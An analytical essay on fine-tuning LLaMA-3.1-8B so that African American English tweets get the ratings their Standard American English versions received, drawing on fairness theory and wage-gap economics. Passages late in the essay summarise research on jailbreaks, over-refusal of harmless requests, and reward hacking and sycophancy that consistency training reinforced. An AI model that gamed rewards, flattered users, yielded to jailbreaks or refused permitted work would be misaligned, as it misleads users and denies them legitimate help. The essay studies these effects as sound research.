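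Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can label more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms, the developers could still close the rest of the gap by labelling fewer white patients as high risk. This would leave more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patients.

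Standard fairness methods often level down because they look for the most accurate classifier that treats groups equally. Changing a borderline decision reduces accuracy only slightly, and every group has borderline cases, so the most accurate solution usually raises one group and lowers the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran the introductory example of FairLearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with each of three fairness measures. They also note that researchers tend to report only the difference between groups, so readers can't tell who gained and who lost. Kondapally and colleagues' main chart of fine-tuning's effects has the same weakness because it shows changes in Cohen's d, which doesn't depend on the score level.

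Levelling down has also happened outside the laboratory. Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusts who sees certain ads, such as those for jobs, to make the audience more balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports experiments with real ads in which the system improved the balance but raised the cost to advertisers, so fewer people saw the ads. This was not a failure under the settlement's measures of success.

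For most traits, using SAE scores as the target levels up. The average AAE tweet's rudeness score falls from 3.15 to 2.37 and its articulation score rises from 3.03 to 3.84, while SAE tweets keep their scores. Using AAE scores levels down, and using the midpoint does some of each. Kondapally and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that SAE scores are less negatively biased. Levelling up is arguably a better defence, because it would hold even if the SAE scores were too generous, as long as a better score helps the writer and harms nobody else.

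That second requirement often fails. If a tweet really is abusive, a lower rudeness score helps its writer but harms the person it abuses. When an employer has ten interviews to offer, raising the AAE applicants' scores moves some SAE applicants out of the top ten, although their own scores haven't changed. Mittelstadt and colleagues would accept such losses when they remove an advantage that the losing group should never have had.

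Using SAE scores as the target also makes AAE scores worse whenever the AAE text had the better score. In the same set of averages, GPT-4.0-mini rated SAE tweets 2.80 for incoherence and AAE tweets 2.22, so fine-tuning towards the SAE scores would raise the AAE tweets' incoherence ratings. These two numbers may be swapped, since Kondapally and colleagues write that this model gave SAE tweets lower scores on negative traits. Even when a trait's average favours SAE, the AAE text will have the better score in some individual pairs.

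A developer could avoid this by requiring that nobody be made worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a rule for groups. They must do equally well on average, and no group may do worse than it would have without the rule. For a single pair, this would mean using whichever score favors the writer, the lower one for rudeness and the higher one for articulation.

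If the target were the lower score in each pair, unstable scores would make all speakers look better. Suppose a model rates any text 2 or 4 for rudeness at random, with equal probability. The average score is 3, but the average of the lower score in each pair is 2.5. LLaMA-3.1-8B often changes its answer from run to run, so part of the apparent improvement would be noise.

### The least-distorting common score

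Statisticians have studied a version of this problem with groups but no pairs. They require predictions to have the same distribution in every group, which they call demographic parity, and look for the common distribution that stays closest to the original predictions. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* that, for squared error, this is the Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. It requires the least total change to the predictions, weighting each group by its size.

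With two groups, the fair prediction for a member of group 1 is

g* = p₁f* + p₂t*

where f* is the original prediction for that person, t* is the original prediction for the person at the same rank in group 2, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. Chzhen and colleagues use salaries as their example. Say group 1 makes up 20% of applicants and its middle member has a predicted salary of $40,000, while the middle member of group 2 has one of $50,000. Both of them should get 0.2 × 40,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = $48,000.

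This theorem doesn't directly apply to dialect pairs. It assumes that each group's predictions are spread continuously, whereas the model's ratings are whole numbers. Demographic parity also doesn't make the scores within a pair equal. If two SAE tweets score 4 and 2 and their AAE versions score 2 and 4, the two dialects have identical score distributions, but the score gap within each pair is 2.

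In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) come closer to the case of matched pairs. They consider a hidden quality, such as a student's ability, that is the same whichever group a person belongs to. They prove that, under their assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of that quality. The best fair prediction is again an average weighted by group size, taken separately at each value. If the hidden quality is what a text expresses, both texts in a pair have the same value, and the average is ws + (1 − w)a, where w is the share of texts in SAE. Their theorem also assumes continuous predictions, so this is an analogy, but it gives the same formula as the direct calculation for one pair.

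The least-distorting target depends heavily on the share of texts in each dialect. In a collection of pairs, half the texts are in SAE, so this target is the midpoint. If 90% of the texts a model will rate are in SAE, the common rudeness score is 0.9 × 2.37 + 0.1 × 3.15, or about 2.45, which is close to the SAE score of 2.37.

Minimising plain rather than squared distances sets the common score at the larger group's score. Jiang and colleagues proved that minimising plain distances, weighted by group size, also minimises the expected number of changed decisions when every cut-off is equally likely. So if most texts are in SAE, using SAE scores as the target should change the fewest decisions. This is an argument for SAE targets, but it depends only on group size and would favour the majority's scores even if they were the inaccurate ones.

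In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues used the privileged group's distribution as the common target, as Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) note in *Matching Code and Law*. Zehlike and colleagues prefer the barycenter, partly because it doesn't impose one group's distribution on everyone else. However, a barycenter with 90% of its weight on one group comes close to doing so. *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024) instead gives two groups equal weight, so that correcting the data changes both by the same expected amount, and describes this equally weighted target as widely used.

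All of these results measure distortion from the scores that the model already gives. Chzhen and colleagues acknowledge that the salaries they start from "might be discriminatory". If τ is the score that a fair judge would give to both texts, the error of the common score is

t − τ = w(s − τ) + (1 − w)(a − τ)

If the fair rudeness score τ for the average pair were 2.6, a weight w of about 0.7 would produce that score. If τ were 2, both of the model's scores would be too high, and even w = 1 would leave an error of 0.37. To choose a weight for accuracy, a developer needs some evidence about τ, especially about which dialect's score is closer to it.

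## Are the scores given to Standard American English the less biased ones?

Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that they could have trained on AAE scores, but they chose SAE scores because these are "consistently less negatively biased in the pretrained models". As evidence, they cite a chart of Cohen's d, the standardised difference between the two dialects' scores. In the chart, three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini) generally give SAE tweets higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. This difference shows which dialect gets better scores, but not whether the SAE scores are fair.

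### A penalty on AAE or a premium on SAE

Suppose both texts of a pair deserve the same score for articulation, and the model gives the SAE text s = 4 and the AAE text a = 2. If τ is the fair score, the gap splits into two parts:

s − a = (s − τ) + (τ − a)

The part s − τ is a premium on SAE, the amount by which the model overrates the SAE text. The part τ − a is a penalty on AAE, the amount by which it underrates the AAE text. Three different fair scores produce the same gap:

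| Fair score τ | Premium on SAE | Penalty on AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Cohen's d can't distinguish these cases either, because its formula doesn't include τ. But training on the SAE score has very different effects in each case. If the fair score is 4, training corrects the AAE score. If it is 2, the AAE score was already right and training makes it two points too high. If it is 3, the AAE score goes from one point too low to one point too high.

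If a model favors SAE when scoring a bad trait like rudeness, it rates SAE text as less rude than it is. Training the model to match its SAE scores will then make it underrate abuse in AAE as well.

The fair score τ can also lie outside the range of the two scores. If τ is 5, the model underrates the SAE text by 1 and the AAE text by 3. So the SAE scores can be wrong and still be less biased, as long as they are closer to the fair scores. For this pair, that means τ is above 3.

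Calling the SAE scores "less negatively biased" is a much weaker claim than calling them "less biased". If two texts deserve the same score, the more favourable of their two scores is less negatively biased by definition, whatever the fair score is. When the fair score τ is 2, the SAE score of 4 is less negatively biased than the AAE score of 2, even though the AAE score is correct and the SAE score is too high.

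The score gap has the same limit. So does another of the study's measures, which adapts the probability ratio that Hofmann and colleagues used for adjectives.

How much of the gap comes from favoring SAE and how much from penalizing AAE could also vary by trait. Among the prejudices that guided the study's choice of traits, seeing standard dialects as more refined seems to favor SAE, while mistaking AAE for a speech disorder seems to penalize AAE. If the model learned both prejudices, SAE scores would be good targets for incoherence but bad ones for sophistication.

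### Two exceptions to "consistently"

The training targets come from LLaMA-3.1-8B rating tweets one at a time. In that setting, its determination scores for the two dialects don't differ significantly, so the chart gives no good reason to prefer SAE scores for determination, even if one accepts the argument from differences.

The other exception, GPT-4.0-mini's higher average incoherence score for SAE tweets, is probably a mistake in the table of side-by-side scores. It conflicts with the chart, whose caption associates incoherence with AAE across all models. It is also odd given the model's articulation scores, which are 3.51 for SAE and 2.87 for AAE. Within each dialect, the model's scores for the two traits have a correlation of about −0.5, so one would expect the dialect with the higher articulation score to have the lower incoherence score.

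Another entry in the same column gives SAE tweets an average aggression score of 1.20 with a standard deviation of 1.08, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5. With that average, the largest possible standard deviation is √(0.2 × 3.8), or about 0.87, reached when every score is a 1 or a 5. Since the column contains at least one error, swapped incoherence scores are more likely than a real reversal. The fine-tuning used only LLaMA-3.1-8B, so its targets are unaffected.

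### The same problem with wages

Labour economists met this problem when they tried to measure how much of the pay gap between two groups is due to discrimination. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) describes the standard method, which Oaxaca and Blinder each published in 1973. The method needs a nondiscriminatory wage structure, meaning what employers would pay for education, experience and so on if they didn't discriminate.

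In a simplified version, schooling is the only thing that affects pay. Groups A and B have on average X_A and X_B years of schooling, and employers pay them β_A and β_B per hour for each year. If β* is the fair rate, the gap in average wages is

W_A − W_B = β*(X_A − X_B) + X_A(β_A − β*) + X_B(β* − β_B)

The term β*(X_A − X_B) is the part that schooling explains. The term X_A(β_A − β*) is the premium that group A receives, and X_B(β* − β_B) is the penalty on group B. Cotton's *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials* calls these last two terms the "benefit" to white workers and the "cost" to black workers. Economists often attribute both to discrimination, though Jann warns that they also include the effects of relevant variables missing from the data.

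Nobody can observe β*, the fair rate. Suppose workers in group A have 14 years of schooling and earn $2.00 an hour for each year, while workers in group B have 12 years and earn $1.50 an hour for each. Their hourly wages are then $28 and $18, a gap of $10. The table splits this gap using four different fair rates, the last of which assumes that group A makes up 80% of workers.

| Fair rate β* | Explained | Premium to A | Penalty on B | Total unexplained |
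|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (A's rate) | $4.00 | $0 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| $1.50 (B's rate) | $3.00 | $7.00 | $0 | $7.00 |
| $1.75 (simple average) | $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.00 | $6.50 |
| $1.90 (weighted by group size) | $3.80 | $1.40 | $4.80 | $6.20 |

Economists have proposed all of these, as Jann recounts. Oaxaca considered using either group's rates and called the choice an "index number problem". Reimers proposed the simple average in 1983, and Cotton weighted the rates by group size in 1988. Neumark, also in 1988, estimated the fair rates by fitting one regression to both groups together. Oaxaca and Ransom showed in 1994 that Neumark's estimate is also a weighted mix of the two groups' rates.

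Neumark's method can understate discrimination. If men have more schooling and employers also pay them more for being men, the joint regression attributes some of that extra pay to schooling. Jann therefore recommends including group membership in the regression.

The choice of reference group also affects estimates from real data. *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions* (Słoczyński, 2018) estimates the unexplained wage gap between white and black men working full time in the United States. In 2004 it was about 11% with white men's wage structure as the reference and about 15% with black men's, though in many other years the two estimates were closer. For maths scores at the start of kindergarten, the unexplained gap was 0.051 standard deviations with white children as the reference and 0.123 with black children. Słoczyński criticises Reimers and Cotton for giving no theoretical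 basis for their mixtures, since it is very hard to guess what wages would be without discrimination.

Dialect pairs avoid part of this problem. If both texts in a pair have the same content, X_A equals X_B, so the explained part is zero and the unexplained gap is the same for any reference. But how much of that gap is a premium for SAE and how much is a penalty for the other dialect still depends on β*, and a developer needs to know this to choose a target. Treating SAE scores as correct, like treating white workers' pay as fair, assumes that the whole gap is a penalty.

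A model that rates one tweet at a time has no fixed total of points to divide between dialects, so scoring one dialect too low doesn't require scoring the other too high. Some economists argue that underpaying one group of workers goes with overpaying the other. That is plausible when an employer has a fixed wage budget, but the argument doesn't transfer to the model's scores.

### Questions with a right answer

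If a question has an answer key, researchers can measure the errors in each dialect separately. Lin and colleagues had AAE speakers rewrite reasoning problems and found that all 13 models did worse overall on the AAE versions, although the drop for LLaMA-3-8B wasn't significant. The largest differences were on planning problems. When given only the question, GPT-4o solved 78% of them in SAE and 31% in AAE. But on logic problems, LLaMA-3.1-70B did better in AAE, solving 89% compared with 77% in SAE.

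Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model that Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned. They used a language model to convert exam questions from SAE into AAE. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 50.6% in the humanities and from 63.1% to 54.4% in science and mathematics. On a separate set of logic puzzles, it fell only from 41.3% to 38.4%. The conversion may have caused some of the drop, although 93.7% of the questions kept their meaning when the team converted them back into SAE.

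This is some of the best evidence for the premise that SAE scores are less biased. LLaMA seems to understand SAE better, and a model should rate a text more accurately when it understands it better. However, a model can understand a text and still give it too much credit for correct spelling. Answering exam questions also has little to do with rating how lazy a writer seems.

The reasoning problems also show the danger of copying SAE outputs. On the planning problems, models solved only 30% of the SAE versions on average, so a typical model trained to repeat its SAE answers on the AAE versions would learn a wrong answer about 70% of the time. When there is an answer key, there is no reason to use the outputs for either dialect as the reference.

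Open-ended schoolwork is harder to score because the grader has to use judgment even with a marking scheme. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 394 answers from 0 to 4. They then replaced one AAE feature in each answer with its SAE equivalent. The average grade changed by 0.02, which could easily be chance. Most of the edited answers still had other nonstandard features or typos, so this was a mild test.

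Siedahmed and colleagues also tried a prompt that described four AAE features and told GPT-4o not to grade on them. The average grade rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and 0.26 for the edited ones. The two averages were nearly equal under both prompts, so we can't use that equality to decide which prompt gave the fairer grades. The researchers would have needed trustworthy grades for comparison. The second prompt also no longer required a complete explanation for full marks, which could account for much of the rise.

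### What reward models prefer

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model to give answers people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from the RewardBench benchmark. Each example has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model is correct if it gives the better answer the higher score.

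The team then converted the examples into AAE using rules for grammar and pronunciation spellings. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model correctly scored a refusal higher in SAE but scored the answer "1234" higher in AAE.

Human annotators supplied some of the benchmark's preferences. For other examples, its creators paired an answer from a strong model with one from a weaker model and treated the strong model's answer as better. All of these preferences are about SAE texts, and Mire and colleagues assume that they also hold for AAE. That assumption is safe for the PIN, but less safe when the answers differ in tone. AAE speakers might prefer a different answer, and a reward model that scored it higher would be marked wrong. The AAE texts may also sound artificial,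 since AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the naturalness of the spelling rules' output at 3.01 out of 5.

Mire and colleagues also compared the raw scores for matched texts, without reference to a correct answer. All 17 models scored the SAE benchmark answers higher than the versions converted to AAE, with Cohen's d between 0.44 and 1.03. On 2,365 pairs written by people, however, nine models scored the AAE texts significantly higher, six scored the SAE texts higher, and two showed no significant difference. These pairs include the 2,019 tweet pairs that Kondapally and colleagues used.

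Reward models are trained to score an answer to a prompt, but here the input was a tweet with no prompt, so it is hard to know what their scores mean. Still, some models favour SAE and others favour AAE on the same pairs. For those nine models, using SAE scores as targets would lower the average score of the AAE texts.

### Human readers

For a trait like rudeness, the fair score has to come from people, who have prejudices. Mire and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Maarten Sap and colleagues found racial bias in toxicity labels, with AAE tweets more likely to be labeled offensive. Sap and colleagues also told some annotators a tweet's likely dialect, and those annotators were less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive than annotators who weren't told.

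That experiment can reveal a penalty on AAE that comparing dialects can't, because the tweet stays the same and only the reader's knowledge changes. Some annotators may have become too lenient once the researchers pointed out the dialect. But someone who knows that a phrase is ordinary in AAE can judge it better, so at least part of the original rating was probably a penalty. The result supports using SAE scores for rudeness more than for intelligence or sophistication, which the annotators didn't rate.

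Teachers' grades aren't a reliable standard either. Siedahmed and colleagues describe earlier research in which human graders penalised AAE grammar more than poor writing. In a follow-up, GPT-4 did slightly better than the humans but still showed bias.

AAE speakers are better placed to judge, though they won't necessarily give both dialects equal scores. In a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues, which Mire and colleagues cite, AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE less favourably than one that used SAE, including for trustworthiness and how well it suited its role. They may have disliked hearing a machine imitate their dialect, in which case their ratings would be weak evidence of how they'd rate a person's tweet. A more direct test would be to ask AAE speakers to rate each text in the tweet pairs separately on the twelve traits.

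### Steadier scores

LLaMA-3.1-8B's ratings are unstable from run to run, but all three models that Kondapally and colleagues tested were more consistent on SAE than on AAE. The difference was large for determination, which LLaMA rated the same in all five runs for 21% of SAE tweets and 5% of AAE tweets.

The training targets are less erratic than this suggests, because each is the most common answer from five runs. Suppose "repeated" means that all five answers matched, and that each tweet has one most likely score and two equally likely alternatives. To give five matching answers for 21% of SAE tweets, the model has to give the most likely score about 73% of the time. To do so for 5% of AAE tweets, it has to give that score about 55% of the time. With ties broken at random, the most common of five answers would then be the most likely score for about 92% of SAE tweets and 69% of AAE tweets.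 So SAE scores would make better targets in the sense that they more often match the model's usual answer.

Refusals make the targets somewhat less reliable. When rating tweets one at a time, LLaMA refused 39% of SAE prompts and 42% of AAE prompts, typically citing rules against profiling or judging people. Kondapally and colleagues excluded these refusals, so some majority votes may be based on fewer than five answers.

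Consistent scores can still be wrong, as they would be if a model gave every SAE tweet a 5 for intelligence, since most of those ratings would be too high. DeepSeek-V3 was the most consistent of the three models, repeating its rating for 53% to 71% of SAE tweets, but it had a larger dialect gap than LLaMA on many traits. In the side-by-side setting, the gap in its average articulation scores was 1.48 points, compared with 0.81 for LLaMA. The extra consistency on SAE could even result from bias in its favor, if tidy spelling and punctuation lead a model to give the same inflated score every time.

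If random noise were the only problem, the best estimate of the fair score would be a weighted average that gives the noisier score less weight. With the AAE score having twice the variance of the SAE score, the SAE score would get a weight of two-thirds. Noise is therefore a reason to lean towards SAE scores, but not to ignore AAE scores. A constant premium or penalty would change the best weight, and rerunning the prompt can't detect one because it shifts all five answers equally.

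## Does training on those scores entrench a preference for Standard American English?

Kondapally and colleagues write that their goal is "not to treat SAE as a normative standard". They want to shrink the gap between the dialects without strengthening the model's preference for SAE. Training could still strengthen that preference, though, because all the targets the model learns from come from SAE text.

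The worry is that training on these scores anchors the model, tying its judgments of all dialects to its judgments of Standard American English. This could happen in three ways, each needing different evidence.

### Premium, measure and preference

Tweets in Standard American English (SAE) get extra points they don't deserve, and training might extend those points to tweets in African American English, and perhaps to any other text the model later rates. This wouldn't change the rankings if every text gained the same number of points, but the number may depend on how carefully a paid worker punctuated the SAE version.

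To confirm this, researchers would need fair scores to compare with the SAE scores, perhaps from readers who know both dialects. A simpler experiment could rule out tidy spelling and punctuation as a cause of inflated SAE scores. Researchers could remove the apostrophes from some SAE tweets, respell "night" as "nite", and have the model rate both versions for intelligence. If the ratings don't change, tidiness isn't inflating the SAE scores. If they do, the model is rating either tidy tweets too high or untidy ones too low.

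Training on SAE scores might also make SAE the measure of quality, so that meaning found only in AAE is treated as noise. A careless translator could turn both "Billy be fighting" (a habit) and "Billy fighting" (which can mean right now) into "Billy is fighting". The two AAE sentences would then have the same target score for aggression, and the model would learn to ignore a difference that should affect the score.

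Having the model rate such sentences before and after training would test this. If the untrained model rates the habitual fighter as more aggressive and the trained model doesn't, training has erased a distinction the model used to make. If the trained model still rates the habitual fighter as more aggressive, the worry is unfounded, at least for habitual "be". If neither model rates the sentences differently, training didn't cause the problem.

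Or the model might learn to give equal ratings but go on preferring SAE when it compares texts or writes its own. There is some evidence for this. When Kondapally and colleagues showed their fine-tuned model both tweets of a pair side by side, Cohen's d shrank for four traits but grew for eight, including intelligence and articulation. (A larger d can come with a smaller score gap, so this isn't conclusive.)

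The dialect the model writes in is even further from what the training covers, since every target is a single digit. Before this training, models already assign higher probability to SAE continuations. It would be evidence against a lasting preference if a trained model continued AAE text in AAE and picked each dialect about equally often when choosing between two texts it rates the same.

### What sociolinguists object to

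People worried about using SAE as the measure of quality before language models existed. The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green describes a "standard language ideology" in the United States, "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language". Schools, the media and the courts promote this bias, which leads people to misjudge a speaker's intelligence or competence at work based on the speaker's variety of English.

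The standard can also be circular. *Standard Language Myth* (2019) discusses the 1993 edition of Merriam-Webster's Collegiate Dictionary, whose editors said they included every pronunciation used by educated speakers. Yet few entries list three or more pronunciations, so the editors must have had a narrow idea of who is educated. A language model that rates SAE writers as more educated may have learned the same circular reasoning from its training data.

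Many educators accept AAE as a legitimate variety but consider it inappropriate for academic work, so they want pupils to add SAE to what they already speak. In *Undoing Appropriateness*, Flores and Rosa (2015) object that this puts the burden on the pupils and does not address the listener's prejudice. They call this listener the "white listening subject", meaning a way of perceiving rather than a particular white person. Such a listener finds racialised speakers deficient "regardless of how closely they follow supposed rules of appropriateness".

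April Baker-Bell makes a related argument in *Linguistic Justice* (2020) about what she calls Black Language. She argues that teaching Black students to switch to White Mainstream English to avoid discrimination leaves the underlying racism in place.

Fine-tuning avoids part of this objection because it changes the model, which is the listener here, rather than asking AAE writers to write differently. But the trained model gives an AAE tweet the score that its SAE translation received. Judging the tweet by what it would have been in SAE is uncomfortably close to the view Flores and Rosa criticise.

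The tweet pairs can't test the claim that writing in Standard American English (SAE) doesn't end the stigma. The model receives only the text, and the SAE versions get better scores on most traits. A proper test would tell the model that a Black writer wrote an SAE tweet and check whether the tweet's score drops.

In *Rethinking Language Barriers & Social Justice from a Raciolinguistic Perspective*, Rosa and Flores (2023) criticise both those who want everyone to assimilate and those who celebrate diversity for treating language as "an isolated site of remediation". They're probably right that equal scores for tweets would leave most racial inequality untouched. That is a reason to expect little from the method, but it doesn't make it harmful.

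A developer can reply that people whose tweets a site is hiding need a smaller gap between dialects' scores now, and that narrowing it doesn't require endorsing SAE as a norm. Similarly, a company can raise women's pay to the men's level because the men's pay is the number it has, without believing that men are the standard for human beings.

This reply works if the Standard American English (SAE) score is just a convenient target. One way to test that is to look at pairs where the African American English (AAE) tweet started with the better score. Someone who only wanted to remove a harm would leave those tweets' scores alone, but training on SAE scores makes them worse.

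The pay analogy is also limited because the target for an AAE tweet comes from an SAE rewrite, whereas the company doesn't work out what a woman's work is worth by having a man redo it. This hardly matters for rudeness as long as the rewrite keeps the insult or the courtesy. But sophistication partly describes how standard a text sounds, so a developer who copies the SAE score for it is applying the norm, whatever the motive. The reply is therefore convincing only for traits that depend on what somebody says rather than how they say it.

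### Why consistency training prefers the clean prompt

Fine-tuning on SAE scores resembles consistency training, which teaches a model to respond alike to different versions of a prompt. Chua, Rees and colleagues introduced the closest version, BCT, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024). They first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer and reasoning. Then they add a misleading cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, with the letter chosen at random. Finally, they fine-tune the model to give its recorded response to the altered prompt, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

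Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 with only one kind of cue, a suggested answer. On new tasks, the influence of suggested answers on the model fell by 86%. Its susceptibility to eight other biases that weren't in the training fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for a control model trained on its own answers to unaltered questions.

The improvement didn't extend to every kind of consistency. When GPT-3.5 had to pick the better of two texts, swapping their order changed its answer 51% of the time, and the trained model's answer still changed 49% of the time. The training also didn't make answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question. Learning to be consistent in one setting doesn't guarantee consistency in another, which may be why equal ratings for single tweets don't reliably carry over to comparisons.

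The method has also worked against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used BCT to cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark. The training also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful.

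Irpan and colleagues use the answer to the clean prompt, the one without the cue or disguise, as the target because they have reason to think it's good. In the jailbreak experiments, they checked this by keeping only examples in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. They warn that without such a filter, consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe.

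SAE text is harder to justify as the clean version than a prompt with a suggested answer removed. Deleting "I think the answer is B" leaves the question intact, but removing the AAE from a tweet means rewriting it in another dialect, because every tweet is written in some dialect. Chua and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with answer order, since any prompt that lists the options must put them in some order. In the 2,019 tweet pairs, the AAE text is the original, so if either text is an altered version, it's the SAE one.

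The SAE targets also aren't filtered. Anyone can tell whether a model refused to help build a bomb, but it's much harder to tell whether a tweet deserves a 4 for intelligence.

The best argument for treating SAE as the clean version is that models seem to understand it better, judging by their accuracy on exam questions. This is a real reason, but it holds only on average, whereas Irpan and colleagues checked each example. A closer equivalent to their check would be to keep a pair only if readers who know AAE agree with its SAE score.

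Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore too much. Chua and colleagues tried tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, and accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Presumably the model had learned to disregard users' suggestions even when it was supposed to follow them. Similarly, a model trained to disregard AAE grammar could miss the meaning of habitual "be".

### When the model's own answers carry the fault

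Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, asked whether a model that learns from its own answers might reinforce its faults. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, which gave them 108 faulty models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. These are the results for BCT, the kind most like the training on SAE scores, with 20 runs per fault:

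| Fault | Runs in which it decreased | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) | 95% | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples) | 95% | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation (relying on an irrelevant cue) | 70% | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes) | 35% | +10.0 |

The rise in sycophancy under BCT could be due to chance. But a related method, which trains the model's internal states to match, raised sycophancy by 18.8 points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

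Irpan and colleagues had found that sycophancy fell instead. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models used at the start. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary models, whose clean answers were usually fine. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their clean answers often contained the fault, and training reproduced it. Africa and Mani also suspect that stable faults persist through this kind of training more than erratic ones. Their sycophantic models followed a template of validation and praise, while their reward-hacking models used many different tricks.

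An SAE premium could be a stable fault of this kind. Kondapally and colleagues use the most common of five answers as the target, which could strengthen the premium. Suppose an SAE tweet deserves a 3, and the model gives it a 4 in 60% of runs and a 3 in the rest. The most common of five answers will then be a 4 about 68% of the time. If the model gave it a 4 in only 40% of runs, the most common answer would be a 4 about 32% of the time, so the vote would weaken the premium.

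The findings apply only partly here, because Africa and Mani created the faults deliberately and none of them involved dialect. The amplification of sycophancy also depended on the type of model, averaging 19.8 points in two base Llama models and −0.2 in the versions further trained on human feedback. Kondapally and colleagues used a model with such training, which is reassuring. However, Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback hardly changed covert prejudice against AAE, so it may not offer the same protection here.

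The spurious correlations may be the closest match to dialect bias. In those tests, the models learned to rate restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue, such as whether a review mentioned the ambiance, much as a model might rate tweets by their dialect. BCT reduced this fault in 14 of 20 runs and the internal method in 6, but either result could be due to chance. This evidence isn't enough to predict whether training on SAE scores would spread a preference for SAE, but the possibility is serious enough to test for.

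### Do equal scores reach the model's internal processing?

A model can give both tweets in a pair a score of 4 because it ignores dialect, or because it detects AAE and adds a point. Either way, the scores would look the same on tweets like those in the training set. But a model that adds a point could misjudge tweets that mix dialects, or fail to help people who write in Appalachian English.

Irpan and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to resist users' opinions. During training, they measured how far apart its activations, the numbers it computes internally, were for the clean and altered prompts. Under BCT, the model's answers became more alike while its activations moved further apart. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared BCT with three methods that train internal states to match. Those three methods work through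 a shared direction in the model's activations, while BCT works through a different one.

So equal outputs don't imply equal processing, though unequal processing isn't necessarily bad. Gautam and colleagues also trained a model not to express distress after a user had repeatedly rejected its answers. BCT almost eliminated the behaviour, while all three internal methods made it worse.

Dialect affects how models process text well before fine-tuning. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) traced the differences between SAE and AAE through each stage, partly with the same 2,019 tweet pairs. A separate model that measures similarity of meaning gave paired tweets an average score of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. Models can therefore detect that the paired tweets mean much the same thing, yet they process them differently.

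The differences begin with tokenization, the step that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. AAE tweets need about 0.07 more pieces per word. Fine-tuning doesn't change tokenization, but tokenization doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Yang gave nine models reasoning problems split into single characters, the accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four.

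Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, matters more. Yang found that nine base models predicted AAE versions of the problems worse than SAE versions, by about 0.56 nats per token, so they typically gave the actual next token in AAE a bit more than half the probability they gave it in SAE.

Yang also compared the gradients of different texts, which are the directions in which training on them would adjust the weights. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity averaged 0.35 between the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem and 0.57 between two unrelated SAE problems. What a model learns from an SAE text may therefore transfer poorly to its AAE version, which is a good reason to train on both, as Kondapally and colleagues do. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Yang's gradients come from predicting the text, while Kondapally and colleagues train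 their model to rate it.

Later training is unlikely to correct these differences by itself, since the reward models Yang tested favored different dialects depending on the topic. In finished models, a simple classifier could identify from the models' internal states whether a problem was in Standard American English or African American English at least 99% of the time.

Yang didn't train any language models, so the study can't show what fine-tuning on SAE scores would change. Even if the classifier worked just as well after fine-tuning, that wouldn't prove the model was still prejudiced, because a model has to detect AAE to read "be" as habitual. The model would be prejudiced if it used the dialect to judge how clever the writer is.

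Removing such information can backfire. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026) reports that deleting certain internal features increased overall bias in tasks about education. It also traces demographic bias to task-specific mechanisms, so a correction that works for rating tweets may not help with hiring decisions.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested ten models for side effects of reducing bias. They used four methods to reduce one bias at a time, concerning race, gender, religion or profession, and then measured all four biases by how often a model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than one that contradicts the stereotype. A rate of 50% means no preference. Reducing one bias often made another worse or made the model less coherent.

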